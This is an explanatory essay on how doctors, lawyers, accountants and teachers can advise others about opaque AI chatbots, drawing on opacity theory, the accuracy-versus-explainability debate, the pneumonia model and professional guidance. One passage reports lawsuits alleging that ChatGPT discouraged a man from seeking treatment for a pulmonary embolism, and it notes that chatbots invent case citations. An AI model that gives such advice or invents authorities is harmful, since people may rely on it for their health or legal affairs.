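# How domain experts should advise others on using AI tools whose internal workings are opaque

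## What opacity is and who advises whom

Doctors, lawyers, teachers and accountants increasingly have to answer questions about artificial intelligence (AI). A tenant asks a lawyer whether a chatbot can draft a letter to the landlord, or a student asks a teacher whether it can check an essay. These professionals know their own fields but often know little about AI, and even the companies that build the tools cannot fully explain how a tool gets from a question to an answer. People disagree about what a professional must know before giving advice on such tools. Some say the professional must understand the tool's inner workings, while others accept good test results or long experience using it.

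A patient sees her blood results on her phone before her doctor has discussed them with her, and she asks whether she may paste them into a chatbot. This situation is common in the United States because federal law requires health organisations to release test results immediately, as WBHM's *Lab results confusing?* explains. *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* (Ruder, 2025) describes Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, who went ahead without asking. Her doctor had messaged her that her tests were fine overall, but the report listed a raised carbon dioxide level and a low "anion gap". She wrote back to ask about them and, while she waited, gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. She took its analysis to her next appointment and, according to Scientific American, felt better prepared to talk with her doctor.

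### Adviser, tool and person advised

Miller's doctor learned about the chatbot afterwards. A doctor whose patient asks beforehand is an adviser, meaning a professional who knows a field, though not necessarily AI, and tells someone else whether and how to use an AI tool in it. The patient, the person advised, will use the tool at home, and the doctor won't see what she types or what the tool replies.

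Much of the writing on opaque AI at work covers professionals who use the tools themselves. A radiologist with a diagnostic program can see both the scan and the program's output, and she can overrule the output if it looks wrong. An adviser cannot check each answer this way, because she has to give her advice before the exchanges happen, and the person who will judge the answers has less training. In The Straits Times' *Doctors, this is why our patients are using ChatGPT*, a physician who had typed their own blood results into the chatbot found it helpful, but added that many patients, unlike doctors, do not know when to ignore it.

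The patient also decides what to tell the chatbot. In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (Benton, 2026), Jordan Dale, chief medical information officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, explains that answers go wrong when patients omit context. He is happy for patients to use the tool as long as they show him the chat. Robert Shpiner, a physician at UCLA, likewise wants to hear both the questions and the responses. In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), he also imagines a chatbot that patients would reach through the practice, so that staff could review overnight questions the next day, much as a nurse reviews emergency discharges. Both ideas would let the doctor see some of what she otherwise misses once the patient goes home. But sharing chats only works if the patient comes back, and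 reviewing overnight questions requires a system that Shpiner describes as a hope.

An adviser's own experience with AI may not help as much as she expects, because she may be using a different product. *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) reports that many doctors now rely on specialised medical chatbots that search the research literature, and that they regard general ones such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as not accurate or current enough for their work. A doctor who has found her own tool dependable has therefore learned rather little about the chatbot her patient uses.

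KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. Nineteen per cent of all adults had used it to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, and 13% had entered personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was that they received results before they could discuss them with a provider, like the patient above. Only 58% of those who had asked about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. So for many people, any advice a professional gives them beforehand is the only professional help they get.

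In a second survey, in May 2026, 29% of adults reported using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). Fifty-six per cent of adults, and 69% of monthly users, were confident that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health, but their confidence does not show that they can. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits over serious harm allegedly caused by chatbots. In one, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism. The other is a wrongful-death suit by the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication. These are allegations, and the survey figures cannot show how common such cases are.

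### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Nearly all of these tools run on a neural network, which is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. An input such as a picture or a sentence is represented as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds the products, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, often replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer, whose numbers are the output.

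A training program, rather than developers, sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, feeds in an example and compares the output with the one the developers wanted. It then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A network trained this way can sort photographs of moles into benign and malignant quite well, even though nobody has written down a rule for telling them apart.

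For a language model, each training example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is whatever came next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually followed. For the network to predict well across a vast body of text, its weights have to reflect much more than grammar. A network that gives a high probability to the right word in the middle of a chemistry textbook must carry information about chemistry in some form, though nobody entered it as a list of facts.

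A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, ratings of competing answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Many current models produce reasoning text, known as a chain of thought, before or alongside the answer. When a patient types a question, the software typically combines it with standing instructions from the company and sometimes with web pages or medical records. The model computes probabilities for the next token. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on the same day.

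The company that runs the model has all the weights, but it can't simply look up why an answer came out as it did, because a person can't follow the whole calculation. A model simple enough for a person to follow is called interpretable, and the formula behind Miller's low anion gap is an example. Laboratories usually calculate the gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium, and the "carbon dioxide" on a routine blood panel is mostly bicarbonate. With invented figures of 140 for sodium, 104 for chloride and 24 for bicarbonate, the gap is 12. If bicarbonate rises to 31, the gap drops to 5. A doctor who knows the formula can see that Miller's two odd values may well be one finding that shows up twice.

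Claude's reply to Miller also came out of a calculation, and in principle an engineer could print every step. For a large model, the printout would contain billions of multiplications for each token, with no labels on the numbers. A weight of 0.017 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on the other weights and on the text being processed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that examining a diagnostic system would not help a doctor understand its output, because the system often contains millions of weighted parameters tied to features it acquired in training. The mechanism, meaning the internal computation that turns the input into the output, is there in full, but people lack a description of it short enough to reason with.

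### Which kinds of opacity an adviser can remove

A system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot say how one led to the other. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. This seems right, because the same chatbot can be opaque to a patient in ways that it is not to an engineer. It also means that an adviser can remedy only some of her ignorance about a system.

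Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 classification distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company's concealment, a user's lack of technical knowledge, and the difficulty of the systems themselves. Müller's "shallow opacity" overlaps with the first two. It covers cases where the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, but the institution behind it could find out. A bank that refuses a credit card because "the system has decided" may be an example.

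An adviser can remove some secrecy by reading what the company publishes, or by asking. According to AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their programs can summarise and explain complicated test results, but that people should not use them to diagnose conditions. Both also say that they do not use health data to train their models. AP adds that HIPAA, the US law that penalises doctors and hospitals for disclosing medical records, does not apply to companies that design chatbots. A doctor can tell the patient with the blood results all of this without knowing how a neural network works. Other facts, such as the exact contents of the training data, are harder to get. Someone knows them, or could find them out, and could tell the doctor, but a single doctor probably has little leverage over a company that prefers not to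 disclose them.

An adviser can overcome a lack of technical knowledge by studying. Once she learns how a language model produces text, she will no longer be surprised that it gives different answers to the same question, or that a fluent sentence can be false. But at best, study will teach her as much as the developers know, and they still face two other kinds of opacity.

Hatherley and colleagues take the terms "training opacity" and "inference opacity" from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. Training opacity means that experts can't say how the training data produced a model's particular weights. Learning procedures are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples, so nobody can practically predict the finished model from its training data. Inference opacity means that experts can't tell, by inspecting the finished model, why it gives a certain output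 for a certain input. Hatherley and colleagues attribute this to the model's size, since it has more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. If Claude had told Miller something false about her anion gap, training opacity would make it hard to trace the error to the texts behind it, and inference opacity would make it hard to say what in the computation had produced it.

Nobody can currently remove either kind of opacity from a large language model. Researchers can study a model's internal states, or approximate its behaviour with post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Neither approach fully explains why the model gave a particular answer.

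It is less clear whether this will always be so. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because there is too much to inspect, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no human is in a position to understand them. They hold that virtually all systems with large training datasets are both. However, their reasons for opacity in principle include mathematics that people do not know yet, which seems more like a temporary obstacle than a permanent one. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for opacity that even experts making their best efforts could not possibly remove. The dispute matters a good deal to philosophers and AI developers, but less to the doctor, who has to answer her patient this week.

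The adviser has another reason not to expect too much from progress on inference opacity. Even if a company could attach a correct and readable explanation to every answer, both would appear on the patient's screen, where the doctor would not see them. She would still need some general knowledge of how the tool behaves with patients like hers.

### From the classifier to the chatbot

The older debate about opacity mostly concerned simpler tools. According to Wood and Rebera, most AI in use until 2022 consisted of narrow systems for specific tasks, and the launch of ChatGPT that November turned attention to systems that people can apply to almost anything. A typical narrow system is a classifier, which sorts inputs of one type into fixed categories. For example, it might label a photograph of a skin lesion "benign" or "malignant".

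A classifier can be completely opaque and still easy to check. Its task and its list of possible outputs are fixed, and the same photograph will normally get the same label unless the developer changes the weights. Researchers can therefore collect a thousand photographs with biopsy results and count how often the classifier is right. Such validation measures how often a system is right on a stated task, for a stated population, against a trusted standard.

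People can ask a general chatbot anything, so nobody can list the questions in advance. Its answer to the patient with the blood results may contain a dozen separate claims, some correct and some not, and a suggestion about what to do next. The answer can change with her wording, what she leaves out and the random choice of tokens. Wood and Rebera also point out that where developers retrain systems within months or weeks, a newer version may make a model obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it.

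Research has only partly kept up with this change. For instance, Hatherley and colleagues' review of the evidence on explanations in medicine relies heavily on a study of radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays using a program that highlights parts of the image. That study differs from the patient's question in two ways, since the tool has one task and its user is an expert who can see the image. Such findings may still apply to a layperson using a chatbot, but researchers need to show that they do.

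Even a product's name doesn't reliably identify what an adviser is recommending. ChatGPT began as a general text chatbot, and CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that it now has a dedicated space for medical records. A doctor who told a patient two years ago that it was fine to ask ChatGPT about a lab result was talking about a system with different inputs, and very probably different weights, from the one the patient would use today.

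## Whether an adviser must know how the system works

A doctor whose patient wants to paste blood results into a chatbot cannot say how the chatbot will arrive at its reply. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this is reason enough for the doctor not to recommend using it. Others think the doctor only needs good evidence that the chatbot's replies are usually right. Holm (2023) calls this position the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*.

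The dispute seems to have stalled, at least in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, covers 34 publications that argue for or against requiring medical AI to be explainable. The reviewers found no consensus and no trend over time. They name Luciano Floridi and Alex John London as figureheads. Floridi wants to make explainability a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, while London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more. Most of the writers reviewed have in mind a clinician who uses the program herself. Some of their arguments are weaker when the user is a patient at home, and a few are stronger.

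### The case for requiring an account of the mechanism

In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout held that a medical program must be able to justify its advice, as people generally expect a human expert to do. A physician who consults a colleague can ask whether the colleague considered some factor, or how much a finding affected his conclusion, and the colleague should be able to show that his answer follows from sound medical principles. Swartout wanted a program to give reasons that a doctor would recognise, about what causes what in the body and what to do about it, and would not have accepted a printout of its calculations.

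Developers of that period usually wrote their programs' rules by hand, so they could at least try to supply such reasons, but nobody writes medical principles into a neural network. A chatbot will give reasons if the patient asks, but it generates them through the same opaque calculation as the answer, and they may not describe how it reached that answer.

One response is to avoid opaque models wherever a mistake could do serious harm. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges developers to build interpretable models instead of opaque ones with added explanations that can only approximate them. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used widely in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone would be arrested for another crime. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person,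 but Rudin reports that a model made of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest just as accurately.

A defence lawyer could read those three rules to a client and check in a minute whether the court had applied them correctly. She can't do this with COMPAS. If a form has 130 entries and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one mistake, and nobody would notice from the final score. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current offence is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know they need to. A lawyer who knows about the omission can raise it in court.

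Rudin thinks the usual objection, that opaque models are more accurate, is often false when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Her team gained more from interpreting the results, which revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

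Interpretable models are harder to build for medical images. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, shares much of Rudin's aim but doubts that very simple models are feasible in clinical medicine, where the recent breakthroughs have come from deep neural networks. He has more hope for networks with some interpretable parts, such as one for mammograms that was designed to compare a new case with old ones, as radiologists do. Conversation is harder still, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can reply to whatever a patient types. Sometimes, though, a simple tool can answer the patient's question. If a patient wants to know her risk of a heart attack, her doctor can send her to a published risk calculator, whose formula anyone can inspect, and advise her not to ask a chatbot for the number.

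When people use an opaque system, they face three problems that Hatherley and colleagues take from the philosopher Maya Krishnan. One, the justification problem, is that a clinician who cannot follow a system's reasoning is not justified in accepting its conclusion. Holm illustrates it with a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with cancer and lists the expected side effects. Her doctor cannot tell her why the system ranked this above less drastic treatments, so they have little to discuss. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* that a treatment decision must fit the patient's values and that she must be able to see that it does. Chan (2023) adds in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that explanation also has a medical benefit, because a doctor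 who can explain a treatment is better able to persuade a patient to continue it when the side effects set in.

The anti-discrimination problem is that bias or faulty reasoning can go unnoticed in a system that nobody can follow. Grote cites a study of programs that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The programs achieved high accuracy, but many of them relied on text markers in the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A network could detect a patient's race or income from similarly indirect clues. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) makes the related argument that when hospitals use AI to allocate medical resources, a fair procedure requires that someone can explain the result.

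The reconciliation problem arises when a user disagrees with a system and has no rational way to decide whether to believe it or herself. Suppose an accountant tells a client that she can't deduct the cost of her home office, but a chatbot's answer is that she can. Perhaps that answer would be correct for someone self-employed, which the client isn't. The accountant can't settle the disagreement by finding this mistake in the chatbot's calculation, but she can show the client the rule in the tax code. That is the kind of justification Swartout wanted, and she can give it without knowing how the chatbot works. Opacity is a bigger problem when no such independent source exists. If a program puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 30% and her doctor thinks it is far lower, neither the doctor nor the patient can look up the right answer.

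Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept for most of the paper that interpretable models may be less accurate, but argue that patients may still do better with them. A diagnosis only helps a patient if somebody acts on it, and experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it is stronger when the algorithm seems opaque to the expert. Doctors also differ in what they want from a program. Some pathologists in a study the paper cites only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge, so they did not need it to be very accurate.

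A less accurate program could lead to more correct diagnoses if doctors followed it more often, as some invented figures show. Suppose that doctors on their own reach the right diagnosis in 80% of cases. An opaque program is right in 92%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so they are right in 86%. A readable program is right in 88%, and doctors follow it 90% of the time, so they are right in about 87%. (This assumes that they are no more likely to follow a program when it is right than when it is wrong.) If doctors always followed the program they were given, they would be right more often with the opaque one.

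Hatherley and colleagues show that a result like this could happen, but they do not report a trial in which it did. They also show that in 2023 there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical systems benefited patients. Their argument is somewhat weaker outside the clinic, because algorithm aversion is most common among experts, and a patient who has asked her doctor whether she may use ChatGPT will probably not ignore its answers.

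### The case for relying on tests

London begins his defence of accuracy with a distinction from Aristotle. An empiric has plenty of experience but no theory. He prescribes chicken to people who want to stay healthy because he has seen it work, without knowing that it works because chicken is a lean meat. A theorist may know that lean meat is healthy without knowing which meats are lean. Aristotle thought a proper science of medicine needs both experience and theory. He also observed that empirics often get better results than people who know only theory, and he warned against demanding explanations equally in every subject.

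London then asks in which fields experts can give the explanations people want from them. Structural engineers can, because they know the materials and loads and can calculate how a bridge will behave before anyone builds it. Doctors often can't, because they know much less about the causes at work in the body. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence of the benefit, and London thinks this was the evidence that mattered.

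He also points out that some treatments turned out to be useless or harmful even though doctors could have explained convincingly why they should work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials refuted this. Trials also refuted the theory behind giving women with late-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. Researchers cut short a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, because those who took the supplements were more likely to develop the disease and to die than those who did not.

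An adviser could make the same mistake with AI. If a company tells her that its chatbot searches the medical literature before it replies, she has learned something about how it works that sounds reassuring, but she still does not know how often the replies are right.

London also compares opaque programs with the doctors they would assist. A doctor constantly adjusts treatment for a patient's age, sex or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested. She often cannot say how she weighed these factors, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure how often a program is right and gradually improve it. If an opaque program finds more cancers than either the doctor or a readable program does, patients will suffer if hospitals reject it. London therefore calls it a "lethal prejudice" to prefer simpler models across the board without assurance that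 patients gain something else in return. Members of the public may tend to agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

London wants regulators to restrict even an accurate system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, as they approve a drug for particular indications, and to discourage other likely uses. Developers should test the system on data from varied places and find out under what conditions it becomes inaccurate. Researchers should then compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and someone should keep auditing it after hospitals adopt it. Few products meet this standard, and a company's claim that its program is 95% accurate is far from enough to show that it does.

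The 2025 review largely agrees with London and adds some arguments of its own, including a mathematical one. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models for a task, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. Requiring explainability can therefore reduce accuracy but never increase it. This is correct, but it applies to the best possible model, which nobody has. Rudin's claim is about the models that developers actually find with limited time and flawed data, and being able to read the results may well help them find a better one.

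The reviewers' argument about consent seems stronger to me than a critic may at first think.

Doctors regularly treat illnesses with no known cause, and they reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. They cannot fully explain these diagnoses either, yet the reviewers found nobody who argues that these patients cannot give informed consent. The reviewers also doubt that an explanation from the AI system would change much, because a doctor who has other evidence about the patient can use it to explain her decision, and without such evidence she cannot judge whether the system's explanation is sound.

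The reviewers also complain that critics of opaque AI often write as if a doctor who uses it uses nothing else. The complaint is fair for doctors but less so for patients, since KFF found that many of them do not follow up with a professional.

### The pneumonia model

Both sides cite the same case. In the mid-1990s researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. About one in ten did. According to *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), the predictions were meant to be used to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. Another program produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

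The pattern did exist in the records. People with asthma tend to seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing, and doctors thought these patients were in such danger that they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients died after intensive care and 10% of other patients died after ordinary care, but that 20% of the asthmatics would have died at home. The records would include the first two figures but not the 20%, because doctors did not send these patients home. A model trained on the records will therefore rank asthmatics as safer than other patients, and a hospital that acts on the ranking will send home the patients who most need to stay.

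For Caruana, the case shows why people have to be able to look inside a model. The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network because it is a simple weighted sum, in which they could see and change the weight for asthma. The network had presumably picked up the same pattern, but they knew to worry about it only because they had also run the readable program. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because doctors had treated those asthmatics aggressively too, and the network would have scored well by rating their risk as low. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers came to believe the network had also associated chest pain and heart disease with lower risk. They realised this only when they saw the pattern in a newer readable model.

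London draws a different lesson from the case. In his view, the model correctly predicted how likely a patient was to die given the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe without it, and the records had too little detail about treatment to show that. With full details of each patient's care, even a simple system would have found that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He adds that every patient in the records received some treatment, so the problem affects all of them, and correcting the weight for asthma leaves most of it in place. Caruana partly agrees. His slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), describe the original model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

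The two readings are compatible, but they lead to different checks. Looking inside a model can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to ask about. But only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma would see that the pattern is dangerous, and the readable program of the 1990s still missed the chest pain and heart disease. Asking how the data came about requires no access to the model and can expose a fault that affects every group of patients, but somebody has to think of the question beforehand.

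An adviser may not be able to see how a model works, but she often knows how the data in her field come about. Suppose a school buys a program to predict which pupils will fail an exam. Pupils who receive extra tuition usually pass, so the program rates them as safe, and the school considers cancelling their tuition. A teacher could see that they may be passing because of the tuition, without knowing anything about neural networks. A lawyer could find a similar flaw in a tool that estimates a client's chances from published judgments, because she knows that most disputes settle before a judge decides them. It is harder to check a general chatbot this way, because its training text wasn't collected to answer any one question.

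### How far a chatbot resembles a drug

Doctors are allowed to prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, but Chan thinks this doesn't justify letting them use an opaque program. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know what it does in the brain, but she knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows the diagnosis, and she can look up what kinds of people took part in the trials and how many of them improved. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may learn how likely it is to succeed, but not which facts about the patient the recommendation was based on.

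In reply to arguments like this one, the 2025 review says that a doctor can also compare her patient with the people in a system's training data. She can do that with a classifier if its developers publish whom they trained and tested it on, but a chatbot's training text comes with no such information about patients.

Doctors also know more about lithium than the trial results. They know that an effective dose is close to a toxic one, so they measure the level in the patient's blood. People can accept not knowing a drug's mechanism partly because they know so much else about it, and much of that knowledge is missing for a chatbot.

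A lithium tablet that a patient buys next year will contain the same compound as the tablets in the trials, but a company can change a chatbot's weights, its standing instructions or the sources it searches at any time. Businesses that build products on a language model can often stay on a specific version for a while, but a patient using the ordinary app gets whatever version the company is running that day.

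The closest equivalent to a dose may be how much the patient types into the chatbot, though the comparison is loose. A question that includes her age, her medicines and all her results will get a different reply from a question about a single number, but she has no leaflet explaining how much to include. Even the same wording can get a different reply the next time.

A drug's indication is the condition for which regulators have approved it. Narrow diagnostic programs have something similar, and Grote notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes AI models for medical use as devices, which must go through its evaluation process. General chatbots have only the line that OpenAI and Anthropic draw between explaining results and diagnosing. A patient may cross that line within one chat, first asking what an anion gap is and, two messages later, what disease she has. Doctors sometimes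 prescribe a drug outside its indication, but in that case a doctor has made the decision.

Drug companies in the United States must pass reports of serious side effects to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them too. A patient who gets a bad answer from a general chatbot can tell the company if she realises the answer was bad, but her doctor has no comparable official register for looking up what has gone wrong for other patients.

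Grote raises a further difficulty, which is that even a narrow medical AI model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. By contrast, doctors can often expect a drug to have a similar effect outside its trial if the trial included people like the patient. He adds that good average performance does not guarantee a right answer in the individual case, but grants that average results from drug trials have the same limitation.

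A chatbot is easier to study than a drug in one respect, because researchers can ask it a thousand questions about blood results in an afternoon without endangering anyone, and can repeat the test after every update. If they regularly tested the version that patients use, and separately checked how patients fare with the answers, London's rule would become workable for chatbots, one task at a time. An adviser who lacks such results cannot use lithium as a precedent, because doctors' confidence in lithium rests on trials and monitoring.

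### What both sides concede

Most of those who ask for explanations would allow opaque systems in some circumstances. Rudin accepts that high-stakes decisions in some fields may require a black box, though she had not come across a case. Holm grants that a doctor may sometimes rely on a system simply because validation has shown it to be accurate, but he asks for more where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. Chan permits opaque AI when a patient who is so ill that she has little to lose gives informed consent, or when the physician can confirm the result independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestion. In 2023 Hatherley and colleagues agreed that opaque systems could benefit medicine substantially, and in 2025 Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accepted that information about a system's reliability can help clinicians justify following or overriding it.

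Those who rely on tests also concede a good deal. London wants evidence that patients fare better, not just a high score on old records. The 2025 reviewers reject most arguments for compulsory explainability, but they find a compelling case against letting opaque systems make decisions on their own.

Grote worries that London's approach leaves doctors little to do but defer to the program, and he prefers models that doctors can partly understand. But he does not think patients need an explanation of each output, which he expects would burden them. He would rather have the doctor explain in general terms how the system works, and a doctor who has never examined a chatbot's internal workings can do some of that.

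By these standards, neither London nor Chan would have the doctor tell her patient to let a chatbot decide whether the blood results need treatment. The patient cannot confirm the answer at home. The doctor could more easily defend suggesting that the patient ask what an anion gap measures, since the patient can check the reply against a hospital's web page, or that the patient use the chatbot to help write questions for the next appointment.

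## The case for working knowledge and professional judgement

A doctor might tell her patient that a chatbot is fine for explaining an anion gap but not for deciding on treatment. She has probably never read a trial of that chatbot, and she certainly can't explain how it works. She is relying on what she knows about her patient and how the tool tends to perform. Some people think this can be enough, provided the adviser has an up-to-date working knowledge of what the tool does well and badly, and the judgement to apply it to each case. Several professional bodies take a similar position in their guidance, and some philosophers have recently defended it.

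### The lawyers' standard

The best-known version of this argument comes from the American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states use as the basis for their own. Under its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, lawyers don't need to become experts in generative AI, but they must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations of the specific tool they might use. Knowing one chatbot well therefore doesn't meet the standard for another. Lawyers can acquire this understanding themselves or draw on someone else's expertise, and they must keep up as the tools change.

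The lawyer must also check what the tool produces, and how thoroughly depends on the tool and the task. According to the opinion, for example, a tool designed for legal practice, or one she uses for a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if her experience with it gives her good reason to rely on it. She can skim a chatbot's list of ten possible arguments because she will research the promising ones anyway. But if it drafts a brief, she must correct any misstatement of law or fact and add any controlling authority it omitted before filing the brief.

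A lawyer doesn't need to know how an AI tool came up with a citation, or to have seen a trial of the tool, when she can look the case up in a few minutes. But her ability to check doesn't help much when she advises others, because a tenant who uses a chatbot to write to a landlord may not be able to tell a real statute from an invented one.

The opinion covers lawyers' own use of AI and does not address what to tell such a tenant. It discusses clients mainly as people whose confidential information a lawyer might enter into a tool. In some cases the lawyer must first get the client's informed consent, which requires explaining why she wants to use the tool, what she would disclose and how others might use that information against the client.

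### What bar associations have added since

State bars have kept the ABA's basic idea and added detail to parts of it. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama’s New AI Ethical Guidance and Its Impact on Legal Departments* (2026), the Alabama State Bar created no new duties, but it expects lawyers to understand what a tool does, what it can't do and how its outputs can fail. The last item is a useful addition because a lawyer who knows that chatbots can produce convincing citations of cases that don't exist is better prepared than one who knows only that they make mistakes.

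California replaced its 2023 guidance in May 2026, according to Internet For Lawyers. The State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3* describes the update as a response to the state's Supreme Court, which had asked the bar to consider addressing agentic AI. An agentic system carries out a series of tasks, such as reviewing documents or taking down a new client's details, without a prompt for each one. Mondaq's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance On AI Use* warns that such a system could bypass the lawyer's judgement. Under the new guidance, lawyers can't delegate professional judgement to AI and must personally read and verify every citation in the papers they file. This is stricter than a duty to check "to an appropriate degree". The bar has also released proposed changes to its rules of conduct for public comment.

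The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved new AI guidelines for lawyers on 31 October 2026. One aim is to keep legal decisions in human hands, according to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026). *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (New York State Bar Association, 2026) contains 20 operative guidelines, including one on agentic AI, and recommends periodic updates. None of the 20 titles mentions clients' own use of AI. The closest one is about public-facing AI systems and the unauthorised practice of law. *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a New York City Bar committee wants to go further and build a national framework into the ABA's model rules.

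Practising lawyers have begun to deal with clients' own use of AI. An article in the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) assumes that clients will use AI and discusses how lawyers should manage it. A client may rely on bad analysis, reveal confidential facts, or create a written record that the other side can demand to see. Law Practice Today's *AI and Legal Ethics* compares two rulings from 10 February 2026, in New York and Michigan, that reached opposite conclusions on whether a client's exchanges with an AI tool were open to discovery. The New York case, *United States v. Heppner*, involved a criminal defendant who had used Claude.

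These rulings are good evidence for the working-knowledge view. A client could get accurate answers from a chatbot and still damage her case by having asked the questions. Neither an accuracy test nor a complete account of the chatbot's mechanism would reveal this risk. Her lawyer can warn her about it because the lawyer knows how discovery works and roughly what the chatbot's provider does with the chats.

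*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes two firms that now discuss clients' AI use at the start of an engagement and cover it in their client agreements. At one of them, in Ohio, lawyers ask new clients whether and how they use AI. Some clients had shared their financial records with chatbots, or had come to expect an outcome because of a chatbot, even when the firm's advice contradicted it.

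### How other professions' standards compare

Accountants have a somewhat more demanding standard on paper. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants writes a code that professional bodies in many countries adopt or follow closely, and its revisions on technology took effect in December 2024. An accountant who intends to use a technology's output must decide whether it is suitable for the purpose. She should consider whether she, or an expert she can consult, can understand, use and explain the technology, whether anyone has tested it for that purpose, and what experience she has with it. For an opaque chatbot, "explain" has to be read in a modest sense.

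In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted guidance that American doctors should be ready to give a rationale for following an AI system's recommendation and should document their reasons for departing from one. This brings back part of what Swartout wanted from medical programs in 1983, except that the doctor now has to supply the reasons.

In England, the Department for Education's 2025 policy paper on generative AI leaves teachers and their schools responsible for the quality of any document they produce with it. Unlike the other three, it also deals directly with use by the people in the professional's care, in this case pupils.

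| Profession and source | Must know | Must check | Must disclose | Use by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (ABA) | What the specific tool can and can't do | Output, to a degree that depends on tool and task | Risks to confidential information, where consent is needed; otherwise it depends on the facts | Silent on clients' own use |
| Accountants (international code) | Enough to judge whether the tool suits the purpose, alone or with an expert | Suitability, including testing and inputs | Limitations of the service, where appropriate | Covers only the accountant's use |
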